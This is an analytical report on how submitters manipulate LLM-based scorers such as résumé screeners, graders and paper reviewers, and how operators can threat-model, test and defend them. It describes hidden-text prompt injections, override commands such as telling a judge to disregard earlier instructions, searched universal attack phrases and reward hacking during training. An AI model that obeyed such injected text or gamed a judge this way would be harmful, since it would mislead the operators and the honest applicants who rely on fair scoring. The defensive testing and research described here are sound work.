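Detection has no effect if F is zero. Suppose an author values acceptance at $1,000 and spends $6 rewording an abstract, including the value of five minutes of work. The edit pays if it raises the chance of acceptance by more than 0.6 percentage points. Better detection of AI-edited text would not change this calculation where conferences allow AI writing help. In the training case, effort is practically zero as well, so even a small advantage in reward is enough to favor manipulation.

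The average score shift can be a poor guide to p₁ − p₀. In Baxi and colleagues' mixed pools, a sentence of praise raised less experienced candidates by three places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2, but it helped in only 41% of trials. If it made no difference in the rest, candidates rose about seven places on average when it helped. An applicant who needs to be near the top of the list would care about how often the sentence helps, not the average gain across all trials.

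### When rivals use the same trick

The value of p₀ also depends on other submitters. In Baxi and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of the added sentences shrank towards zero as more applicants used them, but the researchers measured that benefit against a pool where nobody used them.

An applicant faces a different choice, because leaving the sentence out doesn't make rivals remove theirs. Imagine ten equally good candidates and a sentence that always puts a résumé above those without it:

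- If three rivals use it, the seven other candidates share places 4 to 10, with an average of 7. One who joins the users shares places 1 to 4, with an average of 2.5.
- If eight rivals use it, the two others share places 9 and 10, with an average of 9.5. One who joins shares places 1 to 9, with an average of 5.

The gain is 4.5 places in both cases. In practice, a model might give the sentence less weight as it becomes common, and Baxi and colleagues did not measure what happened to candidates who left it out. But their results do not show that applicants would lose their reason to add it. Everyone could end up adding the sentence to avoid falling behind, without anyone being better off.

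### How a higher bar burdens honest applicants

The pay-off condition is a version of the model in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which describes a game between a Jury, who publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant, who can change the features the rule uses. In the paper's example, a school admits children according to the number of books at home, and parents can raise that number by filling the attic with unread books.

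The Contestant gets −1 for rejection and +1 for acceptance, so it makes a change that turns rejection into acceptance only if the change costs less than 2. This is the pay-off condition with certain success and no detection. The Jury knows the costs and chooses a rule that will still be accurate after people respond to it. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, a classifier built this way beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming.

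When people can inflate a numerical score, the Jury often responds by raising the pass mark. Suppose that people with a merit of 6 or more deserve to pass, that each extra point of score costs $10 of effort, and that passing is worth $10, so nobody will add more than one point. If the pass mark is 6, people with a merit of 5.5 can raise their scores enough to pass. Raising the pass mark to 7 fixes this, because only people with a merit of at least 6 can then reach it.

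But someone with a merit of 6.5 now has to spend $5 on manipulation to get a result they already deserved. If they refuse, they fail. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of such costs over all qualified people the "social burden":

B = E[lowest cost of being accepted | qualified]

Milli and colleagues prove that if an institution becomes more accurate by guarding against manipulation in this way, the social burden must rise. In the example, an institution could choose 6.5 as a compromise, which lets in some unqualified people but asks less of qualified ones. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. For instance, an applicant without a coach or a paid chatbot might have to spend $20 to gain the same point.

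The proof assumes that less qualified people need more effort to reach the same score. This is often false for shallow edits. Hiding eight skills in white text takes no more effort than hiding three, so an applicant with no relevant experience can reach a higher pass mark as easily as one who nearly qualifies. Raising the pass mark would then exclude honest applicants but hardly any manipulators. Raising it makes more sense against an edit with a limited effect, such as rewording an abstract, which typically adds a point or less.

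A detector for hidden text burdens only the honest applicants it wrongly flags. The hand checks on the hireEZ data imply that the rule-based detector wrongly flagged about 110 of some 61,300 honest résumés, or 0.2%. If employers imposed the $500 penalty from the earlier example on every flagged applicant, the average cost to honest applicants would be about 90 cents, compared with $5 in the pass-mark example, but about one in 560 would bear the full $500.

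## How shallow edits differ from adversarial prompt attacks

Shallow edits and adversarial prompt attacks differ in how they affect the scorer. They differ little in effort, since an applicant can hide a command in a résumé as easily as a list of skills. In the notation R = P_θ(X_n, C), the submission belongs in X_n, the material to judge, and only the operator's instructions and other context belong in C. The model receives both as one string of text, and an injected instruction works when the model treats part of the submission as part of C. The model then performs a different task, such as awarding full marks instead of grading. A shallow edit changes the evidence in X_n but leaves the task the same.

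Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, states the condition for injection formally:

∃ t ⊆ candidate text : t ⊆ I

Here I is the part of the prompt that holds the operator's instructions. The formula means that some piece t of the applicant's text has ended up in I. White text and invisible characters are just ways of getting t there without a recruiter noticing.

Shallow edits, such as a hidden skill list or a padded essay, could still affect a judge that takes instructions only from the operator, whereas a hidden command would not. Classifying edits this way is more reliable than looking for commands. In Mu and colleagues' résumé experiment, for example, one hidden text falsely stated that the job requirements had changed. Such a notice is an injection because it replaces the operator's criteria, even if it doesn't order the model to do anything.

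OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of LLM applications, but definitions differ. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a briefing by Bush and Gray from their law firm, defines it as input crafted to make an AI system deviate from its intended behaviour. Read literally, that includes a padded essay, because no examiner intends to reward padding. Baxi and colleagues include self-praise, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish "instruction injection" from "data injection". A broad definition is fine for counting attempts to deceive a scorer, but it is little help in choosing defences.

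### Written by hand or found by search

The difference between shallow edits and adversarial prompt attacks doesn't depend on how someone produced the text. A student can write a command to an essay grader in a minute, or a program can try thousands of versions, and both methods can also produce edits that change only the evidence.

| | Changes the evidence | Changes the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
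| Made without a search | Hidden skill list; padded homework; longer chatbot answers; one rewrite of a paper by a chatbot | Note to an essay grader; hidden command in a manuscript; hand-written text for AlpacaEval |
| Found by search | Reworded abstract; presentation-only edits to a paper; BITE's style edits; empty answers in training | AlpacaEval text with a searched prefix |

The reworded abstract is a shallow edit produced by an optimised attack. Li and colleagues call their abstracts a special class of adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered to make a model err. But a reader sees ordinary scientific prose and cannot tell from the text that a program chose it from 20 candidates. Li and colleagues also think their transfer results understate the risk, because each search used only one reviewer model. A search that averaged scores over several models would probably find abstracts that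 work on more of them.

Empty answers in training count as found by search, even though nobody set out to find them. The AlpacaEval text appears in both rows because a person wrote the command and a program then improved it.

### Universal attack phrases

One well-known searched attack doesn't fit clearly in either column. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text it was added to. Their program builds the phrase one word at a time:

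1. It adds each word in the vocabulary, in turn, to the end of a set of sample texts.
2. A model scores the samples with each added word.
3. The program keeps the word that gives the highest average score.
4. It repeats the process for the next word.

An attacker may not know which judge a system uses, so the researchers ran the search on a stand-in, the small open model FlanT5-xl. They used 40 summaries to find one set of phrases and 24 chatbot replies to find another. With a 20,000-word vocabulary, finding a five-word phrase on 40 summaries would take 4 million scorings. These all run on the attacker's own computer, and anyone can then reuse the phrase for free.

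The phrases transferred to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and ChatGPT, which then gave maximum scores regardless of the text's content. But they had little effect on pairwise comparisons, even on FlanT5-xl itself.

The search selects a phrase only by how well it scores. The result could be praise, part of a command or nonsense, so it is hard to tell whether the model is misreading the evidence or changing its task. The judges were also early models, and the method has done badly in more recent tests.

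### Does searching beat writing by hand?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Li and colleagues who reworded abstracts, built a testing program called RobustJudge in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. It runs 15 attacks: eight use fixed text or simple edits, and seven use a search. The researchers had a small model write deliberately poor answers and checked these by hand. They then tested whether each attack made a judge raise its score for a poor answer or stop preferring a good reference answer.

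They compared the hand-made and searched attacks against four judges on machine translation. A fixed template that combines several known injection tricks came first with every judge on every measure. It succeeded in 94.6% of pointwise tests and 51.1% of pairwise ones. The best searches used the judge's feedback to revise a whole answer. Gradient-based attacks and Raina and colleagues' word-by-word method transferred poorly, and their average effect was negative after an adjustment for answer quality.

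Both success rates for the template are hard to interpret. The pointwise measure subtracts the change in an automatic quality score from the change in the judge's score and counts any positive result as a success. Adding a command to a translation makes it less like the reference, which will usually lower the quality score, so the attack can count as a success even if the judge's score doesn't move. In pairwise tests, an attack succeeds whenever the judge fails to choose the reference answer. A judge that always chose the first answer would fail half the time without any attack.

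RobustJudge reports large differences between tasks in how often the judges failed to choose the reference answer. But it averages each task's results over three attacks, so they do not show whether searching helps more on some tasks than on others.

| Task | Pairwise attack success |
| --- | --- |
| Summarising code | 74.0% |
| Summarising text | 69.6% |
| Generating code | 61.7% |
| Translating code | 44.9% |
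| Translating text | 35.3% |
| Logic, mathematics and factual knowledge | 28.3–30.9% |

Judges were more reliable on questions with a definite answer, probably because errors in those answers are easier to identify. The choice of judge mattered at least as much. In mathematics, the average success rate was 6.8% against Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% against Mistral-7B, two open models of similar size.

In a separate test of ten judges, attacks on GPT-5 had a pointwise success rate of 82.8% but raised its scores by an average of only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, as we would expect if the success rate counts many attacks that barely changed the score. Attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, raised its scores by an average of 2.6 points. One hand-written attack, which told it to disregard its earlier instructions, raised them by about 8.6 points.

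The operator's own prompt can also greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Against Mistral-7B, an attack that imitates a completed answer succeeded 37.5% of the time with one widely used judging prompt and 96.3% with another. Li, Xu and colleagues then improved the weaker prompt piece by piece and reduced the rate to 14.2%.

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that automated search did slightly better than hand-written attacks, though the margins of error overlap. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the score by at least two points or changed the verdict. On two Gemma 3 models, a program that repeatedly varied its best attempts succeeded 72.3% and 73.8% of the time, compared with 67.7% and 67.4% for the best hand-written attack. The two studies may disagree because this program used the judge's responses to improve its attacks,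 whereas the weakest searches in RobustJudge used a different model.

Searching seems to help rewording more than it helps commands. In Kaneko's experiment, searched paraphrases raised paper scores much more than plain ones did. An author who rewords an abstract has to discover which wording the reviewer prefers, while a command already states the result the attacker wants. But searching can also make a command work on a judge that would otherwise ignore it, as it did for the AlpacaEval text with the Llama judges.

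### Why separating instructions from data is only half a defence

If injection means that submitted text gets into the instructions, the obvious defence is to keep the two apart. Barach's ResumeShield prepares a résumé in four steps:

1. It keeps only the text that a reader would see on the page.
2. It deletes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets.
3. It removes phrases that match known commands.
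4. It puts the remaining text between two markers and tells the model that everything between them is data, never instructions. It first deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so that an applicant can't close this "fence" early.

Barach tested it on 104 invented documents, 72 of which contained commands. Half the commands used well-known wording, and the other half were paraphrases designed to evade the filter. With no defence, all 72 succeeded. The first three steps together let 12 through (16.7%), while the fence alone stopped all 72.

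The fence's perfect result is true by construction. Barach used a simple program in place of an LLM and wrote it to obey commands outside the fence and ignore those inside. Barach says this openly and does not expect perfect protection from a real model, but argues that separation should still beat filtering. RobustJudge's tests of defences on real judges point the other way:

| Defence | Remaining attack success | Change (percentage points) | Normal scoring preserved |
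| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markers around the submission | 61.1% | +1.4 | 93.4% |
| StruQ, adapted | 59.8% | −6.5 | 84.1% |
| LLM that looks for attacks | 27.3% | −32.4 | 66.7% |
| Re-tokenisation | 16.8% | −42.9 | 29.7% |

Markers made no useful difference. StruQ normally trains a model to take instructions only from a reserved part of the prompt, but the adapted version changes the prompt without training the model. Markers apparently do little without that training, and many operators cannot retrain their model because they rent it from another company. The filters stopped more attacks but were too disruptive for ordinary use. The LLM detector rejected a third of honest answers, and re-tokenisation, which splits words into unusual pieces, badly distorted normal scores.

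Suppose a model respected the fence perfectly. An applicant has four of the eight skills in a job posting and falsely lists three more in ordinary black type. The model ignores any commands in the résumé, compares the listed skills with the posting as the operator asked, and counts seven. The applicant gets a higher score even though the fence worked as intended. Barach accepts this limit and treats visible false claims as a problem of truthfulness, not injection. Padding and reworded abstracts also get through because they are part of the material the operator wants the model to assess.

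The defences therefore cover different manipulations:

| Defence | Injected command | Hidden skill list | Visible shallow edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separating instructions from data | Works if the model respects the boundary | No effect | No effect |
| Reading only visible text | Removes hidden commands | Removes the list | No effect |
| Looking for commands | Catches familiar wording | Little effect | No effect |
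| Checking claims against other evidence | Little effect | Catches false claims | Catches false claims, but not padding |
| Rewriting the text or correcting for length | Uncertain | Little effect | Can remove part of the gain |

### Visibility, deniability and rules

ResumeShield also has a detector, which missed four of the 72 commands, all of them visible paraphrases. An attacker can evade searches for familiar wording and hidden text by paraphrasing the command and leaving it visible. But a visible command to the screening software would look bad to any recruiter who read it. Barach calls this the "concealment dilemma". Applicants who use shallow edits don't face it, because a visible list of skills looks normal.

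A hidden command is also easier to punish. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, fined two lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500) for putting white text in a petition. The text told an AI system to contest the petition only superficially and to leave its documents unchallenged, according to Bush and Gray, who call the fine the first reported court sanction for prompt injection in litigation. The target was Galileu, an AI tool that helps Brazilian labour judges draft decisions. The wording would suit an opposing lawyer's software at least as well, since contesting a petition is normally the other side's job.

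Galileu detected and blocked the text, but the court still fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the case and referred them to the bar association. It ruled that they had breached their duty of good faith by inserting the command, whether or not it worked.

The court could rule this way because the command was good evidence of intent. An order to an AI system is much harder to explain innocently than other hidden text, such as a skill list that might have come from a template. Bush and Gray point out that scanned documents and accessibility features can also contain invisible text for legitimate reasons, and they recommend reviewing flagged files instead of rejecting them automatically.

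An employer who finds a false skill in the visible text of a résumé can reject the applicant for lying, without a rule about AI. Rewording is harder to regulate. Yang and colleagues note that their presentation-only edits break no current conference policy. A lawyer who repeated the strongest argument in a petition to impress an AI tool would also be hard to punish, since lawyers do this for human readers too. In both cases, only the purpose of the writing is objectionable. Records of a search for higher-scoring wording could prove that purpose, but they stay on the author's computer.

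### Do frontier models resist only instructions?

In the Wharton grading experiment, injected commands had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.5 and very little on GPT-5.2. Rewording papers raised the ratings they got from GPT 5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because these are different models, the results don't show that the best models resist injected commands but are still vulnerable to shallow edits.

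These results come from different models doing different jobs. The Wharton researchers also used two fixed commands, while the rewording studies searched many versions for the best one. A command tuned for the grader might have done better, and a single rewrite by a chatbot does much worse than a search.

Some recent models clearly do not fit the claim. Gemini 3 Pro gave higher grades to longer papers that contained a command. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested hidden commands on conference papers with low initial scores and found the GPT-5 family much more resistant than several other models. One explicit command substantially shifted Gemini 3 Flash's reviews, and repeating it did not reliably increase the effect. The wording of the command mattered most, followed by its position in the paper. Gemini 3 Flash also responded to reworded abstracts, so it is vulnerable to both types of manipulation.

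Experiments with hidden commands on other models also gave mixed results. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested three wordings on 50 papers, and all three raised ratings from DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-OSS-20B. The strongest told the reviewer not to highlight weaknesses. In *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025), a disguised command got a score of 35 out of 35 from Mistral Small 22B, but the study classed Gemini 2.5 Flash as robust.

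Tests of both types of edit in the same setting are more informative. Baxi and colleagues compared a sentence of praise with a command on two models and three groups of candidates. The command produced the larger gain in five of the six combinations of model and group, and the two gains were almost equal in the sixth. With GPT-4o-mini and equally qualified candidates, praise improved the candidate's rank in 7.4% of trials, and the command did so in 59.7%. This is the opposite of what the claim predicts, but neither was a frontier model, and one sentence of praise is a weak shallow edit.

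Mu and colleagues' résumé experiment, which included GPT-5, also tested both types. An invented job history generally worked better than an instruction to rate the candidate highly, which supports the claim. But the false notice about the job requirements, which changes the task, was usually the most effective, so models that resist a direct instruction may still accept false criteria.

Tests on a commercial judge weakly support the claim. Li, Xu and colleagues tried several standard attacks on Alibaba's PAI-Judge, and the scores hardly moved. They then used a search to revise a flawed answer and added long, irrelevant text to the end. The overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10, depending on the length of the added text. This result comes from a single answer, and padding was unreliable, since some lengths reduced the score to about 1 on a second version of the judge.

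A fair comparison would give the same models five versions of each submission: the original, one with a hand-written command, one with a command found by search, a simple rewrite, and a rewrite found by search. Both searches would need the same budget. The models would then have to review the final versions again, because the scores that guided each search are partly luck. Human reviewers who did not know which version they had would also need to rate the originals and the rewrites, to check that merit had not changed.

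With 100 papers and eight AI reviews of each version, the final scoring would take 4,000 reviews. Li and colleagues paid about $1 for a search with 120 reviews, so at that rate the final reviews would cost about $33 and the two searches about $200. Larger models would cost more, but the human reviewers would probably still be the main expense. Until someone runs such a test, the claim is plausible for Claude Opus 4.5 and the GPT-5 family and wrong for Gemini 3 Flash.

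## What to put in threat models and test first

An operator who has to approve a scorer this month cannot wait for that experiment and has little time for testing. Several security researchers think most academic research on attacking machine learning is wrong to focus on optimised attacks, because people who attack real systems mostly use simple tricks.

### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for this view. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They also studied data from a security company's working detector for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not classify some 9,000 pages with confidence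 and sent them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found easy tricks, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo, that security experts have known about for decades.

Real systems also surround the model with other defences. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the four layers of Facebook's spam filter. The first layers block attacks that rely on volume, such as sending many test messages. Few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The filter also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer gets little feedback to guide a search.

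*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what outsiders can do to their systems. While 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs, only 4.1% reported that outsiders could also see the model itself, and white-box attacks require both. About 37% allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, although most of the black-box attacks in the research the paper reviewed needed that many.

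Microsoft's internal red team, which had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024, reached a similar conclusion. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. For example, one model usually refused illegal requests that the testers typed, but often complied when they placed the instructions on top of an image. The paper recommends trying simple techniques first and attacking the whole system, not just the model.

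### How far this evidence goes

These three sources are less independent than they look. A talk by Grosse helped prompt Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite that paper to support their own lesson. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for software that detects network intrusions, but it also relies on Apruzzese and colleagues.

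Each source also has gaps. The phishing sample contained pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would miss any page that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot prove attackers never use gradients. Grosse and colleagues relied on practitioners' accounts of their own systems and did not survey people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, which probably excluded many operators of LLM judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not give success rates for each technique, and their examples concern harmful content and stolen data, not inflated scores.

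An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that someone could try random changes and keep the best one. Li and colleagues also searched for better abstracts without gradients, using models that an author could rent, so a limit on queries to the real system would not have stopped the search.

The hireEZ data have a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues found no optimised attacks, but they looked only at hidden text, and an abstract optimised by search reads like any other. The evidence therefore supports testing simple edits first, but it doesn't justify leaving search-based attacks out of the test plan.

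### Where standard frameworks put shallow edits

Operators often start a threat model from a published framework, where shallow edits are easy to overlook. Such edits fit NIST's taxonomy, which would class a padded essay as an integrity violation by an attacker with black-box knowledge. But OWASP's list begins with prompt injection, so a team that works down the list will first test for injected instructions, which a shallow edit doesn't contain.

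MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its closest match to manipulating an AI scorer is probably model evasion, which means making a model misjudge an input. Bullwinkel and colleagues label their own tests with ATLAS techniques where they can. They label instructions placed on top of an image as prompt injection. But their test for gender stereotypes in an image generator is labelled only for access to the model, which doesn't describe what went wrong. A label that vague would be just as unhelpful for a padded essay.

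ATLAS also lists real cases. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reviewed them but excluded any that relied on human effort alone, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. That rule made sense for a study of automated attacks, but an operator who applied it to a scorer would exclude most of what applicants and students do to manipulate their scores.

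Bullwinkel and colleagues' own format for describing an attack suits shallow edits better, because it doesn't assume that anyone means harm. It would also cover a student who pads out of habit, an applicant with someone else's template, or a training algorithm. Here is an invented entry for an essay grader:

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | The upload page, text extraction, LLM grader and pass mark |
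| Actor | A student who wants to pass, or one who always writes too much |
| Procedure | Add a summary of the question and a second conclusion |
| Weakness | The score rises with length |
| Impact | A fail becomes a pass |

A threat model for a scorer also needs numbers for the share of submitters who make the edit and the harm a wrong decision causes. Without them, an operator cannot compare a weak trick that many people use with a strong one that few people use.

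### Counting the errors

Suppose an employer receives 100,000 applications. One in a hundred contains a shallow edit, and one applicant uses an optimised attack.

| | Shallow edits | Optimised attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance of flipping the decision | 10% | 90% |
| Expected wrong decisions | 100 | 0.9 |

The optimised attack is nine times as likely to work, but the shallow edits cause about 111 times as many errors. An employer who could fix only one of these weaknesses should fix the one the shallow edits exploit.

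The numbers are invented but plausible. Hidden text appeared in about 1% of the hireEZ résumés, and a flip rate of 10% is within the range Mu and colleagues found for hidden keywords with most models. The true share of applications with shallow edits could be much higher than 1%, because the hireEZ count doesn't include false skills listed in visible text.

Random variation in the scores could matter more than either kind of manipulation. If scoring an unchanged application twice gives a different decision 2% of the time, 2,000 of 100,000 applicants would get a different decision on a second try. An employer who tests only for manipulation would miss this.

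### When the priority reverses

The order changes if enough people use the optimised attack. In the example, 112 copies, only 0.11% of applications, would cause more errors than all the shallow edits. This could happen quickly if someone published a text that works on a popular screening system.

The order of priority can also change if one error is catastrophic. Suppose a typical flipped decision wastes an interview that costs $100, so the shallow edits cost $10,000 in total. Suppose also that the optimised attacker is an impostor applying for a job as an anaesthetist, and that hiring them would cause $1 million of harm. If passing the screen led straight to the job, the expected loss would be $900,000, and the optimised attack should come first.

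But this assumes that shallow edits never help an equally dangerous impostor. If one of the 100 applicants who benefited from a shallow edit were such an impostor, the expected loss from shallow edits would be about $1 million, and they would again be the first attacks to test. A high cost of error is therefore a reason to test that decision more thoroughly, but it justifies testing optimised attacks first only if the people who could do the most harm are also the ones likely to use them.

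### Do AI assistants make searches cheap?

The calculation assumes that optimised attacks are rare, but AI assistants could make them more common. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a tweet by Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. He thought the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than the optimisation itself. Coding assistants help build such tools, which weakens one of the main reasons to expect attackers to avoid optimisation.

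The abstract search scored 5 on the Common Criteria scale, and 4 of those points were for the time and skill needed to write the program. If an author's assistant wrote it in an afternoon, the attack would score 1, the same as an applicant's hidden skill list. An assistant would also make shallow edits easier, but those already take only minutes.

Assistants don't give an outsider access to a company's model or training data. It therefore makes sense to separate two kinds of optimised attack:

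- Searches on the submitter's own computer, or on a rented model, belong in the threat model now. An operator should watch for signs that they are spreading, such as websites that offer to tune résumés for AI screening.
- Attacks that need the real model's gradients or its training data can usually wait. They become more urgent if the model is public, or if an insider might want to help a submitter.

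### A test order

The table shows a possible plan for 200 submissions. At the rate Li and colleagues paid, each scoring costs roughly 0.8 cents.

| Step | Scorings | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Score each unchanged submission ten times | 2,000 | $17 |
| 2. Make four edits that should not matter and score each version five times | 4,000 | $33 |
| 3. Try six copied tricks, with five scorings each | 6,000 | $50 |
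| 4. Rewrite each submission once and score it five times | 1,000 | $8 |
| 5. Run a search with 120 scorings, then score the winner five more times | 25,000 | $208 |

Even the search is cheap, though larger models would cost more and staff time would probably cost more still. The main reason to leave it until last is that its results are hard to interpret until the operator knows, from the earlier steps, how much a score varies by chance and how much a single rewrite would have achieved.

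**Repeat scoring.** A model may score the same submission differently each time, even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used this setting to audit four models and still scored each of its 210 résumés 20 times to allow for variation. With the noise that Yagubyan measured, scoring an edited version five times and the original ten times would leave an uncertainty of about 0.33 points in one submission's score change. Averaging over 200 submissions would reduce the uncertainty from noise to about 0.02 points.

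*Can AI Judge You?* also offers a way around the difficulty of measuring merit. For 14 jobs in India, it used generated baseline résumés that met every stated requirement and nothing more, so the correct decision was to shortlist them. To test whether the model rejects candidates it should, an operator could create a matching set of résumés that each lack one requirement.

**Edits that should not matter.** Suitable edits include changing the spacing, the typeface or the order of two equally important sections. The operator should record falls in score as well as rises, because an honest applicant could lose a job over layout even if nobody is trying to manipulate the scorer. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) tested whether small changes to a résumé affect how hiring software ranks it against a job posting or summarises it. It found that ranking models could be as sensitive to changes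 unrelated to demographics as to changes that signalled race or gender.

**Copied tricks** come next. They include hidden skills, repeated paragraphs, memorised sentences and known commands. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handmade attacks on chatbots spread through online forums much more widely than machine-made ones, so forums and videos are good places to collect these tricks. The operator should report results for commands separately from those for shallow edits, because the two need different defences. The test should use real files, because pasted text would bypass extraction and parsing.

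**Rewriting and search.** Many honest submitters will have an ordinary chatbot rewrite their work once, so human assessors should compare some of the rewritten versions with the originals. The search program should get the same feedback an attacker would get under the threat model. On a homework platform with instant scores, it can use the real grader. For a job application, it should use a different model and submit only the final version to the employer's system.

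A judge that supplies training rewards should be tested in a different order, because the training algorithm already searches for flaws and can exploit one serious flaw thousands of times. The developer should start with a short training run and read the outputs, or sample many answers from the model and see which worthless ones the judge accepts.

### What to report

An average score shift tells an operator little about decisions. The results below are invented, for a test on 200 rejected résumés:

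| Test | Accepted afterwards | More than with rescoring | Cost per attempt | Cost per extra flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescoring, no edit | 6 | – | – | – |
| Hidden skill list | 26 | 20 | $5 | $50 |
| One rewrite | 18 | 12 | $4 | $67 |
| Search with a ready-made program | 30 | 24 | $6 | $50 |

Six of the unchanged résumés passed on a second scoring, so those flips don't count towards any edit. The last column is the cost of one attempt divided by the extra chance of success, which for the skill list is $5 divided by 10%, or $50. Ignoring any penalty, an edit is worthwhile if this cost is less than an interview is worth to the applicant.

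The search has the highest flip rate and costs no more per flip than the skill list. But if an applicant had to pay $300 for the program and used it once, the cost would be $2,550. The report should therefore give the cost of developing an attack separately from the cost of repeating it.

Estimates of attacker cost should include people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Most attack papers count queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition to get past a phishing detector, the winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But among the leading teams, the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so ranking by time might have reversed the order.

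The report should also cover transfer by giving separate attack success rates for the model that guided the search and for at least one other model. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attacks succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, but at most 33% with realistic, imperfect knowledge. Reporting only the full-knowledge rate would greatly exaggerate the threat from outsiders.

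For each defence, the operator needs to know how many false alarms to expect at the real rate of manipulation. If 1% of 100,000 applicants manipulate their résumés, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest applicants will flag 990 of them, alongside at most 1,000 manipulators.

### How much accuracy a defence can cost

Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with one that resists attacks but makes more mistakes on normal inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that contain an attack, cₙ the cost of an ordinary error and cₐ the cost of an error caused by an attack. Rearranging their condition for breaking even gives the largest loss of accuracy, z, that the defence can justify:

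z = p·cₐ·A / (cₙ(1 − p) + p·cₐ)

This assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the resistant model is as accurate on attacks as on anything else. It also ignores the cost of building the defence. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks in 1% of inputs, the results are:

| Cost of an error caused by an attack | Largest justified loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Same as an ordinary error | 0.95 percentage points |
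| 10 times as much | 8.7 points |
| 100 times as much | 47.7 points |

A defence against shallow edits should add even fewer mistakes if those edits flip only 10% of decisions. If attacks appear in 1% of inputs and all mistakes are equally harmful, the limit is about 0.1 percentage points, or one extra mistake per 1,000 decisions. The LLM detector that Li, Xu and colleagues tested rejected a third of honest answers. At the same attack rate, it would add about 33 mistakes for every attack it stopped, even if it stopped them all and each would otherwise have succeeded. Using it would be justified only if mistakes caused by attacks were at least about 33 times as harmful as ordinary ones.

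Operators can estimate p by having experts check a random sample of decisions, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If 300 random submissions contain no manipulation, the true rate is probably below 1%. This works for false claims and hidden text, but experts can't reliably tell when an author has searched for abstract wording that raises the score.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need attack-resistant models, because changes elsewhere in the system are cheaper. The antivirus product Cylance is an exception among their cases. Researchers found text that Cylance treated as a sign of safe software, and adding it to malicious files made the product classify them as harmless. Finding the text took reverse engineering, but adding it was as easy as stuffing keywords into a résumé. Even so, Raff and colleagues consider a more resistant model one of the few workable remedies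 in this case.

### Defences outside the model

The best-supported defence against hidden data is to compare the rendered page with the extracted text, as Zhang and colleagues' image-based detector does, but this does not catch a false skill written in visible text.

Checking claims does address false skills, though the evidence is indirect. In Mu and colleagues' experiment, keywords with no support in the job history were usually the least effective content. An employer can check only the shortlist. If 5,000 of the 100,000 applicants make the shortlist, they include all 100 who got there through a shallow edit, so this covers every successful manipulator with a twentieth of the work, although it doesn't help the honest applicants they displaced.

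Human checks near the pass mark catch small shifts better than large ones. The phishing company similarly sent uncertain pages to experts. Take the earlier example with a pass mark of 6, a noise level of 0.5 and a submission whose true score is 5.4. Suppose a person reads everything that scores between 5.5 and 6.5. An edit that adds 0.6 points lifts the submission above 6.5, where it passes unread, 16% of the time. An edit that adds 1.5 points does so 79% of the time. Operators who expect large shifts, such as those from an invented job history, should also check a random sample of high scores.

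Another option, suggested by Raff and colleagues, is to retrain the model regularly, so that an attack developed on the old version may fail on the new one. But an LLM judge's average marks can change between versions, as Sunkavalli found, so the operator would have to reset the pass mark each time.

A new defence also needs a new round of tests. Microsoft used repeated cycles of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a fix can introduce new risks. For example, AlpacaEval's length correction reduced the benefit of long answers but increased the null model's win rate.

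### Two tickets for every applicant

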